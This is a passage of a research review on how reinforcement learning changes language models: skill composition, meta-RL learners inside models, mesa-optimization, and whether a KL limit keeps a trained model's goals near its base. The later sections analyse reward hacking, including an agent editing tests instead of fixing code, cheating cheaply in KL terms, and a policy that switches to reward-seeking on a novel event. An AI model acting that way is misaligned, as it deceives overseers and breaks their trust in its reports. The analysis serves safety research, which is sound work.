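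They then varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and included only two-operation problems in that setting. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems there. At 1%, RL extended the model's ability in that setting to problems with 20 operations.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports the same kind of threshold for problems that combine remembered facts with information in the prompt. RL produced strategies absent from the fine-tuning data, but only if the model had already learned the separate skills well enough.

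### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

A shortcut in the grammar is a fixed string, so the small Transformer could have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B, a pretrained four-billion-parameter model, had to simplify Boolean circuits. These are chains of logical operations such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). They replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens, fine-tuned the model on examples that removed one operation at a time, and then trained it using GRPO with a reward for the final answer.

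Within the token limit, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that needed no shortcut, but it rarely solved problems that needed one, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four increasingly hard groups of 40, with 16 attempts per problem. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none contained an invalid step.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorising strings wouldn't have worked. These are the shortcuts that the researchers examined, where X and Y can stand for any expression:

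| Shortcut | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, the expression in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can remove it. RL therefore taught a method that carried over to a related case. The fourth shortcut is a standard law of Boolean algebra that was very probably in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data. The model didn't use it, which suggests that it wasn't simply recalling textbook rules, but also shows that the transfer was narrow.

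### Composing known functions

In an earlier study, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the task was to predict the output of functions that transform strings. The researchers gave meaningless names to 25 functions, such as one that removes repeated adjacent letters and one that sorts the letters. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does on its own. They then trained copies of the model in different ways, without showing the definitions, and tested them on function combinations that were not in this second stage of training.

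| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first row directly tests the assumption that chaining functions adds no errors. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, so under that assumption the model would have solved 81% of the pairs. RL on pairs taught some of the missing skill, and the model then solved 64% of them. Under the same assumption, that implies about 80% accuracy per function and 51% on three functions, almost twice the observed result.

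Extra attempts didn't let the starting model catch up. On problems with five functions, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Before RL, the model's mistakes usually came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. After RL on pairs, most came from carrying out an individual function incorrectly.

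Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama may have learned to compose functions in pretraining, in which case RL amplified an existing skill. Llama had almost certainly read a lot of code with nested function calls. The first training stage also used about 116,000 examples with only one function each, which may have taught the model to stop after the first function. If so, RL was partly undoing that habit. The comparison with rejection fine-tuning is also less clean than in the grammar study, because rejection fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times as high as RL did.

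A transfer test suggests that the model learned something more general about combining steps. Yuan and colleagues taught some models the basic skills for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Without RL, a model with these skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model with the string training but without the Countdown skills failed completely.

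Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model with RL on Countdown, leaving out every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C. The model still learned to use this pattern and longer ones that contain it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training.

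Some combinations were harder to learn than others. In expressions like A/(B − C/D), the model has to choose the first division before it writes the complicated part that makes that choice useful. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were correct 61% of the time when they divided a single number by a three-number expression, compared with 88% when they divided one pair of numbers by another.

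### When the parts don't combine

Several studies have found that training a model on skills separately isn't enough for it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at individual mathematical skills, but the models usually failed on problems that required two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to training that never rewarded combining skills.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations, using tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. RL on single operations barely improved performance on sequences, whereas RL on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest when a solution had to combine results from separate branches. The models were nearly perfect at the single operations in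 these tasks, but after RL on single operations alone, their accuracy on the full task fell to almost zero as problems grew.

They also prove a bound that replaces the simple arithmetic of multiplying success rates:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × average error on single steps

*C* measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in a full solution. For a task with *T* steps, *C* is at least *T*. With an average error of 1% and ten steps, perfect coverage guarantees a failure rate of no more than 10%. But if some situation is ten times as common in full solutions as in training, *C* is at least 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. A model can then fail often despite a low average error, because its mistakes may occur in the situations that single-step training rarely includes.

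In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a more serious negative result. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers, where some problems required finding the result and others an unknown starting number. When the model had already learned to work both forwards and backwards, RL raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47% to 96%, mainly by teaching it which method suited which problem. When it had learned only to work forwards, its accuracy on longer problems with an unknown starting number stayed at 11% after RL. Guessing would score 9%, so its few successes probably contained little worth reinforcing.

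Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran RL on problems with three to five linked parts. RL helped considerably if fine-tuning had included two-part problems, and not at all otherwise. They note that this is in tension with Yuan's result, but the two experiments started RL at different difficulties. Yuan's RL training used pairs, which the model could sometimes solve. Theirs started with three or more parts, so the model without two-part examples had no intermediate step to learn from.

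That explanation accounts for only some of the results in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026). The model had to write a program that transforms a grid of coloured cells, given example inputs and outputs. When fine-tuning had covered only one-step programs, GRPO produced no successful two-step programs, as we would expect if none ever appeared in the rollouts. But even when fine-tuning had included two-step programs, GRPO improved results on two-step tasks by only 2.1 points at 64 attempts and not at all at 256 or more, and it didn't improve results on three- or four-step tasks.

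The difference may be that Yuan's prompts name the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out, whereas in the grid task it must also discover which of 119 operations to use. Each extra step can multiply the number of possible programs by up to 119, and getting better at short programs may do little to narrow the search for longer ones.

Training on combined problems can help a lot when the starting model already has some success. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of existing problems so that the second required the answer to the first. A four-billion-parameter model trained with RL on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78% with the pairs and 58% with the original problems.

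### What counts as a new procedure

A procedure can reasonably be called new if it appears nowhere in the earlier training data and RL makes the model use it reliably, even if the data contained all its parts. The shortcuts in the grammar study meet this standard, because the researchers generated all the pretraining text and every step in it used a single rule. The circuit shortcuts probably meet it too, but nobody can search all of Qwen's pretraining data to confirm this. Learning when to work forwards or backwards doesn't meet it, because fine-tuning had demonstrated both methods.

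RL could reinforce each shortcut only after the policy had sampled it, so someone could still argue that RL only reweights. But this makes "reweighting" a much weaker claim, because the policy sampled short pieces and not complete solutions to the hardest problems.

The standard also depends on what we count as a part. All computer programs consist of a few basic operations, so almost any procedure is a combination of old parts if the parts are small enough. Having the parts doesn't guarantee that RL can find the procedure, because the policy must also sometimes sample intermediate combinations that earn more reward than the alternatives.

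## Can on-policy RL build a new learner inside a language model?

Two groups showed in 2016 that on-policy RL can build a learner inside a network with no pretraining. But a language model already learns in context, so it may be easier for RL to improve that existing learner than to build another. Recent experiments mostly fit that expectation, but none tested directly for a separate learner.

### Learners from random weights

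Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used nearly the same set-up:

1. Start with a recurrent network with random weights. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, which serves as its memory.
2. Draw a new task from a large family, such as slot machines with different odds.
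3. Let the network act many times on that task, and feed each action and its reward back in as inputs to the next step.
4. Keep the internal state for as long as the task lasts, and clear it when a new task begins.
5. Use an ordinary on-policy RL algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total reward over the whole task rises.

No fixed choice does well on every task, so the network has to identify the current task. Its weights are the same for all tasks, so only its internal state can store information about the current one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that training on total reward over several episodes also makes early exploration worthwhile. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if training reaches its optimum, the network behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the best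 possible policy when the distribution of tasks is known but the current task is not.

Both groups began with multi-armed bandits. Each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise nothing, and the player has a limited number of pulls. Wang and colleagues trained a network with only 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights. On new bandits, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than Gittins indices, which are close to the best possible. These results average the best five of 100 training runs with randomly chosen settings, so they don't represent a typical run.

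With the weights frozen, any improvement during a task had to come from the network's activations. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

Duan and colleagues tested larger bandits. These are the average total rewards:

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
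| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did as well as the standard algorithms except on the longest and largest problem. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate Gittins' choices on that problem, and it matched Gittins. So the network could implement a better learner than the one RL had found. They saw a similar pattern in random worlds with ten states and five actions, where the network beat every standard algorithm over 10 episodes but fell slightly behind the best one over 100.

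The learner inside the network can differ from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandits whose odds shifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. They then described its choices with a simple learning rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is a learning rate. The rule fitted best with a higher α in the fast-changing episodes, where old information goes out of date sooner. The training algorithm's own learning rate, by contrast, didn't respond to the odds in an episode.

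### Why exploration didn't prevent it

A policy can acquire a bandit learner in small steps, without first having to sample the complete strategy by chance. Suppose a two-armed bandit where each arm's success probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A random policy succeeds on half its pulls. After a success, the expected success probability of that arm rises to 2/3, while the other arm's is still 1/2. Raising the chance of repeating a winning choice from 50% to 60% therefore adds 1.7 percentage points to the success rate on the pull after a success. Smaller increases give proportionally smaller gains.

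A random policy repeats a winning choice half the time, so RL has plenty of examples of this to reinforce from the first batch. A policy that always repeats a win and switches after a loss succeeds on about 59% of pulls in the long run, compared with 67% for always choosing the better arm. Remembering one pull is therefore enough to get more than half of the possible gain over random choice. Remembering two pulls helps a little more, and keeping a running estimate for each arm helps more again, so each step increases reward before the policy has learned the next one.

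Wang and colleagues also found that a network could learn to give up immediate reward for information. They trained it on a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one gave 5. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling the informative arm once and then the best arm four times yields an average total of 20.55, compared with 11 for searching the other arms one by one.

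This could also happen in stages. A random policy pulls the informative arm first in one episode out of eleven. In those episodes the network can learn to use the clue, because doing so earns 5 instead of 1 on every later pull. Once it uses the clue reliably, pulling the informative arm first earns the most reward. Training also included a gradually fading bonus for random choices, which would have kept the informative arm in the rollouts long enough for both stages.

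Training was less likely to produce a learner on harder tasks. In one, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures and had to discover which earned a reward, then keep choosing it for the rest of the episode. Even with the best settings, only 43% of runs reached top performance with a two-layer memory, and 26% with a single layer.

These results refute the strong claim for RL in general. Both groups used on-policy algorithms, so sampling from the current policy doesn't stop RL from building a learner. Duan and colleagues' algorithm, TRPO, also limits the KL of each update, so small steps don't prevent it either. But neither group's networks had an earlier learner that RL could have reused, or a base model to stay near.

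### Is a learned learner a mesa-optimizer?

A learner that RL builds may come with a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the usual framework for this worry and cites Duan's work as evidence that networks can learn optimization algorithms. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything.

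Training is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches with is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training reward but not the mesa-objective, which can be anything that led to good results in training. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors, or for red things. The two objectives give the same behaviour until the agent enters a maze with blue doors. An agent is pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the training reward in training but not elsewhere.

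Learned learners and mesa-optimizers overlap, but they aren't the same. A network can learn from reward by repeating winning choices, without searching through plans. A network can also be an optimizer without learning anything new, for example if it plans routes on a map it memorised in training.

We often can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of network we have. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a two-step task from neuroscience, in which each first choice usually leads to one place and sometimes to another. After reaching a reward by an unlikely route, a player acting on simple habit repeats the first choice, while a planner switches to the choice that more often leads there. The network switched, which neuroscientists conventionally interpret as planning, but Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations are possible. For example, the odds of each route never changed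 between episodes, so the network could have memorised a rule for when to switch.

It is hard to say what a learned bandit player is pursuing, because in training its reward input always matched the reward that adjusted its weights. If someone later fed in a different signal, we would expect the network to adapt towards that signal, since it has no other information about which arm is good.

### What the inherited learner does with reward

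A pretrained language model can also receive a record of earlier attempts and their scores as text in its prompt. Models often do better with such a record, and some researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores cause the improvement. They gave each model its own earlier attempts at coding problems and at tasks in a simulated science lab, and compared true scores with random scores, no scores, and flipped scores, where the best attempts got the lowest.

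The records improved Qwen-3.5-9B's performance about as much with random scores or no scores as with true ones. Even with flipped scores, the model did much better than without any record. Showing it ten earlier programs made it more likely to reproduce one of them (34% of the time, up from 16%), and this effect was stronger for the worst program than for the best. True scores shifted the balance only slightly towards the best program.

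Kwon and colleagues also gave six models a fixed record of scored attempts at each of 60 coding problems. The record didn't help in 213 of the 360 model-problem pairs. In 133 it helped, but true scores did no better than random or flipped ones. True scores beat both in only 14. That count probably understates the effect of reward, because it excludes ties. If scores were irrelevant and ties never happened, true scores would come out on top in about a third (49) of the 147 pairs where the record helped.

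The tasks partly explain the contrast with Wang's network, which fell to chance without its reward input. A bandit gives no other information about which arm is good, whereas a language model can often judge whether a program looks right by reading it. Still, on these tasks the inherited learner behaves more like imitation than RL, so RL training has plenty to improve, either by adjusting this learner or by building a different one.

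### Select, extend or build

RL that makes a language model better at learning within its context could have done one of three things:

- **Selection.** The model uses an existing learning procedure more often, or at better moments. Zhai and colleagues reached this kind of conclusion about their agents' search strategies.
- **Extension.** RL adds something to an existing procedure, such as a better rule for what to try next, as it built shortcuts from single rules in the grammar that Abdulsalam and colleagues studied.
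- **A separate learner.** RL builds a procedure that would keep working if the inherited one were gone.

Any learner in a language model has to use information from earlier text, so even a separate new learner would share some basic parts with the pretrained one. The practical question is whether the new learner depends on the parts specific to pretrained in-context learning.

RL can reinforce an existing learning procedure from the first batch because the policy already samples it. If a model learns from its earlier attempts in a tenth of its rollouts, making that behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from the base model. RL can't reinforce a new procedure until it affects the rollouts. By the time the new procedure's parts have begun to form, the model may already be getting most of the available reward with the inherited one. If the inherited procedure succeeds 95%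 of the time, two thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no failure, and GRPO gets no signal from them.

KL measures how much the model's outputs change, not how the model computes them. A separate learner that wrote the same text as the inherited one would add nothing to the KL, so a low KL from the base model is a weaker reason than it seems to expect RL to reuse the inherited learner. A KL penalty favours reuse only when the new learner behaves differently, but it would have to behave differently to earn more reward.

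A separate learner is more plausible the worse the inherited one does at the training tasks, because RL then has little to strengthen and failures keep supplying a signal. Training on many environments also helps, because a strategy that works in one game fails in the next, while learning from experience is useful in all of them. Long training gives a new procedure time to develop through intermediate stages. But if the inherited learner never succeeds and partial progress gets no reward, RL has nothing to reinforce. The most favourable tasks would be like bandits, where the inherited learner does badly but each small improvement raises the reward.

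### Training language agents to learn from their attempts

Duan and Wang used meta-RL, in which RL rewards a system for learning well within each task. Several groups have applied meta-RL to language models, with the conversation history replacing the recurrent network's memory.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already fine-tuned reasoning model, on five games: Wordle, Hangman, Minesweeper, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors. The model played each game three times in a row, with the hidden information unchanged and the earlier attempts still in its context. Its reward was the number of successful attempts. They trained it for 100 steps using GRPO with no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same games with a reward for single attempts.

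They then tested both copies on two games that were not in training, a maze that the player sees only one square at a time and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden code:

| | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success on the third attempt | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind, success on the third attempt | 27% | 21% | 59% |
| New states explored on the second attempt after failing the first | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |

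The meta-RL model improved with each attempt on both games, while the ordinary RL model soon levelled off or got worse. Mastermind is the clearer evidence, because ordinary RL also produced most of the gain on the maze. Each attempt at Mastermind allows only three guesses, so carrying clues from one attempt to the next helps. But the training included Wordle, where the player also narrows down a hidden answer from feedback on guesses. The meta-RL model may have learned to do this across attempts without becoming a better learner in general.

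Larger models gained more, especially on the third attempt. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 overall, though its success rate on the first attempt sometimes fell. Lin and colleagues suggest that it used the first attempt to gather information, much as Wang's network gave up reward for a clue.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave the model more help. After each failed attempt, a prompt asked Qwen3-4B to write a reflection on what went wrong, and training rewarded the reflection according to how well the next attempt went. Each model had up to three attempts at Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. We can work out from their results how often a model succeeded on its second attempt after failing the first:

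| Task | Before RL, prompted to reflect | Best ordinary RL method | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Minesweeper | 2% | 6% | 40% |
| Online shop | 1% | 5% | 52% |

Meta-RL had a lower success rate on the first attempt than ordinary RL in two of the three tasks. In Minesweeper, it solved 44% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 52% for ordinary RL, but 74% by the third attempt, compared with 55%. The meta-RL model also did better on two kinds of household task not seen in training. On one, which involved cooling objects, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RL and 43% before RL.

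Prompting the starting model to reflect didn't give it anything like this ability to recover. But that model solved fewer than 7% of problems on its first attempt, so it may have failed to improve because it could barely play the games, rather than because it couldn't learn from failure.

Much of the learning in this system depends on the written reflections. When Jiang and colleagues removed them and kept only the record of earlier attempts, success on Sokoban within three attempts fell from 56% to 35%. When they kept only the reflections, success stayed at 56% on Sokoban and rose on the other two tasks. A language model can write and follow advice before any RL, and the engineers used a prompt to tell it when to do so. The result is therefore consistent with selection or extension. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar design, with written reflections as the memory, to train agents that adapt to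 an opponent over several games.

Lin and colleagues didn't ask for reflections, though their prompt did tell the model to use information from earlier episodes. In one of their examples, the trained model listed the routes that had failed and chose another. This also looks like an inherited ability that RL made more frequent and more useful. The run used about 6,400 rollouts, which is very little experience for building a learner, though Wang's small network needed only 20,000 episodes. Because the model already has so many parts that RL could use, the shortness of the run doesn't rule out extension.

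The closest language-model counterpart to the 2016 bandit studies is *When Greedy Wins*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on five-armed bandits of 50 pulls, using PPO without a KL penalty. Some runs rewarded the model with the bandit's own payouts, and others rewarded it for making the same choice as UCB. The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even on bandits with six times as many pulls as in training and on bandits with a different kind of payout.

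The trained models were greedier than UCB, however. After a few bad results, they sometimes abandoned the best arm for good, and did so more often than the same models before training. Their greediness raised their average reward but made their failures worse. Even models rewarded for copying UCB often outscored it by choosing more greedily. So RL changed how the models chose arms without simply making them copy UCB. They may have learned a new rule, or RL may have strengthened the greedy habit that language models already show on bandits.

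Chen and colleagues also put part of the learning in the prompt, which listed at every step how often the model had pulled each arm and the arm's average payout. The networks of 2016 had to compute and remember these figures themselves, whereas here RL had to change only the rule for choosing an arm from a short table. The result is good evidence for extension or selection, but it can't show whether RL would have built the ability to compute and remember the figures.

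### Looking inside trained models

Studies of how RL changes a model's internals have mostly covered mathematical reasoning rather than in-context learning, but they still help show how readily training reuses what the base model already contains.

The clearest evidence that RL reuses a model's existing machinery comes from steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to the model's activations at one layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. At many layers, a single vector recovered a substantial share of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't keep track of anything about the current one. It can only change how the existing machinery runs, so that machinery must account for this share of the gain.

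*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar argument. It finds directions in base models' activations that correspond to different kinds of reasoning steps, and steers the models along them. This also fits selection, because the base model can take these steps when steered.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning did something closer to extension. The researchers identified a direction in a base model's activations linked to backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model already had the representation, and fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. RL might extend a learner in much the same way, by connecting representations the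 base model already has to new behaviour.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the attention heads that mattered for mathematics before and during training. During SFT, many additional heads became important, and most remained so until the end. During GRPO, few did, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways. This agrees with Rojas Nunez and colleagues' finding that RL preserved more of the original circuit than SFT did.

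RL may recruit heads that were already doing something useful. Park and colleagues took some of the heads that became important only after training and halved their activity in the starting model. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. This is weak evidence, because the drop is only from four problems to one.

Studies of model internals and of language agents both suggest that RL selects and extends the learner inherited from the base model rather than building a separate one. But the conditions in these studies made reuse more likely, because the models were already competent at mathematics and the meta-RL runs used only a few games. A leading developer's training covers far more environments for far longer, and may include tasks on which the inherited learner does badly.

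### Tests that could tell the outcomes apart

Researchers could compare the trained model's learning curve with the base model's, using the best prompt they can find for the base model. The tasks should come from families absent from both pretraining and RL, such as invented games with arbitrary rules. If the base model improves as quickly with some prompt, RL probably only selected an existing procedure. If it doesn't with any prompt they try, RL may have extended an existing procedure or built a new one, though researchers might still find a better prompt.

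The comparison needs to separate skill at the game from skill at learning. One way is to put the trained model's early attempts into the base model's context. If the base model then does as well as the trained model on the next attempt, RL has mainly taught the model to gather better information. If it does worse, RL has also changed what the model can do with that information or how well it plays. Comparing the two models' scores on the same game with the rules fully explained would help to distinguish these last two possibilities.

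Flipping the scores, as Kwon and colleagues did, would be a useful check on a bandit with meaningless labels. A model that learns from reward should then move towards the worst arm and end up below chance, while one that merely imitates its record would change much less.

Another possible test uses tasks that never repeat. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model reads a batch of another model's attempts and writes instructions for it. The score is how well the second model then does on different tasks. A model can't score well by remembering answers to problems it has seen, so researchers could use this test to check whether meta-RL improves learning in general.

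Learning curves can't show whether RL extended an existing learner or built a separate one, but disabling circuits might. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Switching these heads off in small models with only attention layers removed almost all of the models' in-context learning. The evidence was only suggestive for small models that also had other kinds of layer, and the researchers didn't run the experiment on their largest models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that learning from a few examples in the prompt is driven by a different group, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples illustrate. The two groups resemble each other, so the researchers switched off the strongest heads of one kind but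 spared any that also ranked in the top 2% for the other.

To apply this to meta-RL, researchers would find both groups of heads in the base model and disable them in the trained one. The outcomes predict different results:

| What RL did | Best-prompted base model on unfamiliar tasks | Trained model with the inherited circuits disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Selected an existing learner | Learns about as fast as the trained model | Stops learning from its attempts |
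| Extended an existing learner | Learns more slowly | Stops learning, or learns much less |
| Built a separate learner | Learns more slowly | Loses ordinary in-context learning but still learns from its attempts |

A model that stops learning might simply have lost the ability to read its own history, so researchers would need to check that it can still answer simple questions about earlier attempts and play well when the prompt gives it the solution. Other attention heads can also take over for missing ones, which could make an inherited learner look like a separate one. The third result would therefore be convincing only if ordinary in-context learning stayed broken throughout.

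Researchers could also run the same meta-RL on two models that are as similar as possible, except that one can't learn in context. They might pretrain that one on text in which earlier passages never help to predict later ones, or keep its in-context learning circuits switched off during RL. Either method would probably also damage its language ability, so they would have to compare the two models on tasks that need little language, such as bandits.

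If only the ordinary model became a good learner, that would be strong evidence that RL needs the inherited procedure, at least with that amount of training. If both models did, that would show that RL can build a learner in a language model that hasn't inherited one, as it did in the small networks of 2016. RL might still have reused the inherited procedure in the ordinary model, and disabling the circuits for that procedure would help show whether it had.

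## If the trained model stays close in KL, do its goals stay close too?

The model's goals don't necessarily stay close. KL compares what two models write on a given set of prompts, and a model can write the same text for different reasons. Even on those prompts, a small KL allows a large change in a long plan. A model can therefore stay near its base and still come to pursue something its developers didn't want, whether or not RL has produced a new learner inside it.

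### The case for KL as a safeguard

RL systems trained from scratch have often found absurd ways to score well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an agent that got a high score in a racing game without completing the course. A language model has already learned a lot about what people normally do when RL begins, and each update shifts probability towards sampled behaviour that scored well while changing the rest as little as possible. If a developer asks such a model to make a slow test suite run faster, we would expect it to speed up the tests rather than delete them. Deleting them might score better, but RL can't reinforce that behaviour until the model samples it.

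A limit on KL caps how often the trained model can take actions that are rare in the base model. Suppose the base model takes some harmful action in one of every million responses. If the trained model's reverse KL from the base is at most 0.1 nats per response, it can take that action in at most 1.2% of responses. With a limit of 1 nat, the maximum is 9.5%.

The guarantee is useful only if the total KL is small and the harmful action is rare in the base model, and often one of these conditions fails.

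### What a small KL leaves room for

An agent may write 50,000 tokens on a long task but make only a handful of decisions that matter. Suppose that at one of those decisions, the base model would edit the tests instead of fixing the code one time in 1,000. Training the agent to always edit the tests there adds ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats of KL, or about 0.00014 nats per token when averaged over the task. After making that choice, the base model would have continued in much the same way as the agent, so the later tokens add little KL.

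Gibberish adds far more KL, because it is improbable at every token. Fifty tokens in a row, each with a base probability of one in 1,000, add 345 nats. A KL penalty is therefore good at keeping text fluent, but it does much less to prevent a fluent argument for cheating.

Harmful behaviour may not be rare in the base model, because human writing contains so much deceit and self-interest. If the base model already cheats in one rollout out of 20, a trained model can cheat every time with a KL divergence of only about 3 nats from the base model.

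### Why an imitator can't rule out what it has never seen

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL limit is unreliable when the base model is only an imitation of people we trust. Pretraining makes KL(trusted || base) small, and a KL penalty makes KL(trained || base) small, but neither makes KL(trained || trusted) small. Suppose the trusted people never take some harmful action, while the base and trained models both take it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(trusted || base) is 0.005 nats and KL(trained || base) is zero, but KL(trained || trusted) is infinite.

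Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the trusted people act. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. The imitator then shifts weight towards programs that predict the record well, and predicts the next action with a weighted average of them all. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the record so far. Write a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing high reward.
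2. The twin has made the same predictions as the original, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. The twin has less weight only because it is longer.
3. The extra code has to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for actions that score above some threshold. If this takes Δ bits, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator must give the switch at least that much probability. An RL agent that makes the switch certain pays at most Δ ln 2 nats, or about 0.7 nats per bit.

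The agent adds this amount to the KL divergence only once, however long it keeps acting. The argument also depends on high-reward behaviour having a short description, which it usually does, because "search for whatever scores best" is a short program even when the resulting behaviour is complicated.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the shortest code that recognises an event that has never happened gets longer. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

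The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists at a modest KL, but not that training would find one. If Δ is 100 bits, the switch adds 69 nats of KL, which a developer could easily overlook in a long task. But the switch's guaranteed probability is only about one in 10³⁰, so on-policy sampling would almost certainly never produce it by chance. Here, limits on exploration protect us much better than the KL limit does. That protection weakens if the model can work out the strategy by planning, or if training rewards smaller steps towards it. Real language models are also far from ideal Bayesian imitators, and may give the switch much more or much less probability than the bound.

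Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, works worse than limiting KL, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. They recommend keeping the KL limit but measuring it from a more cautious imitator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true trusted policy is among those hypotheses, an agent's KL from the trusted policy is no larger than its KL from the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

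### An agent that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues ran RL on an agent built on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The agent's design capped its total KL from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation.

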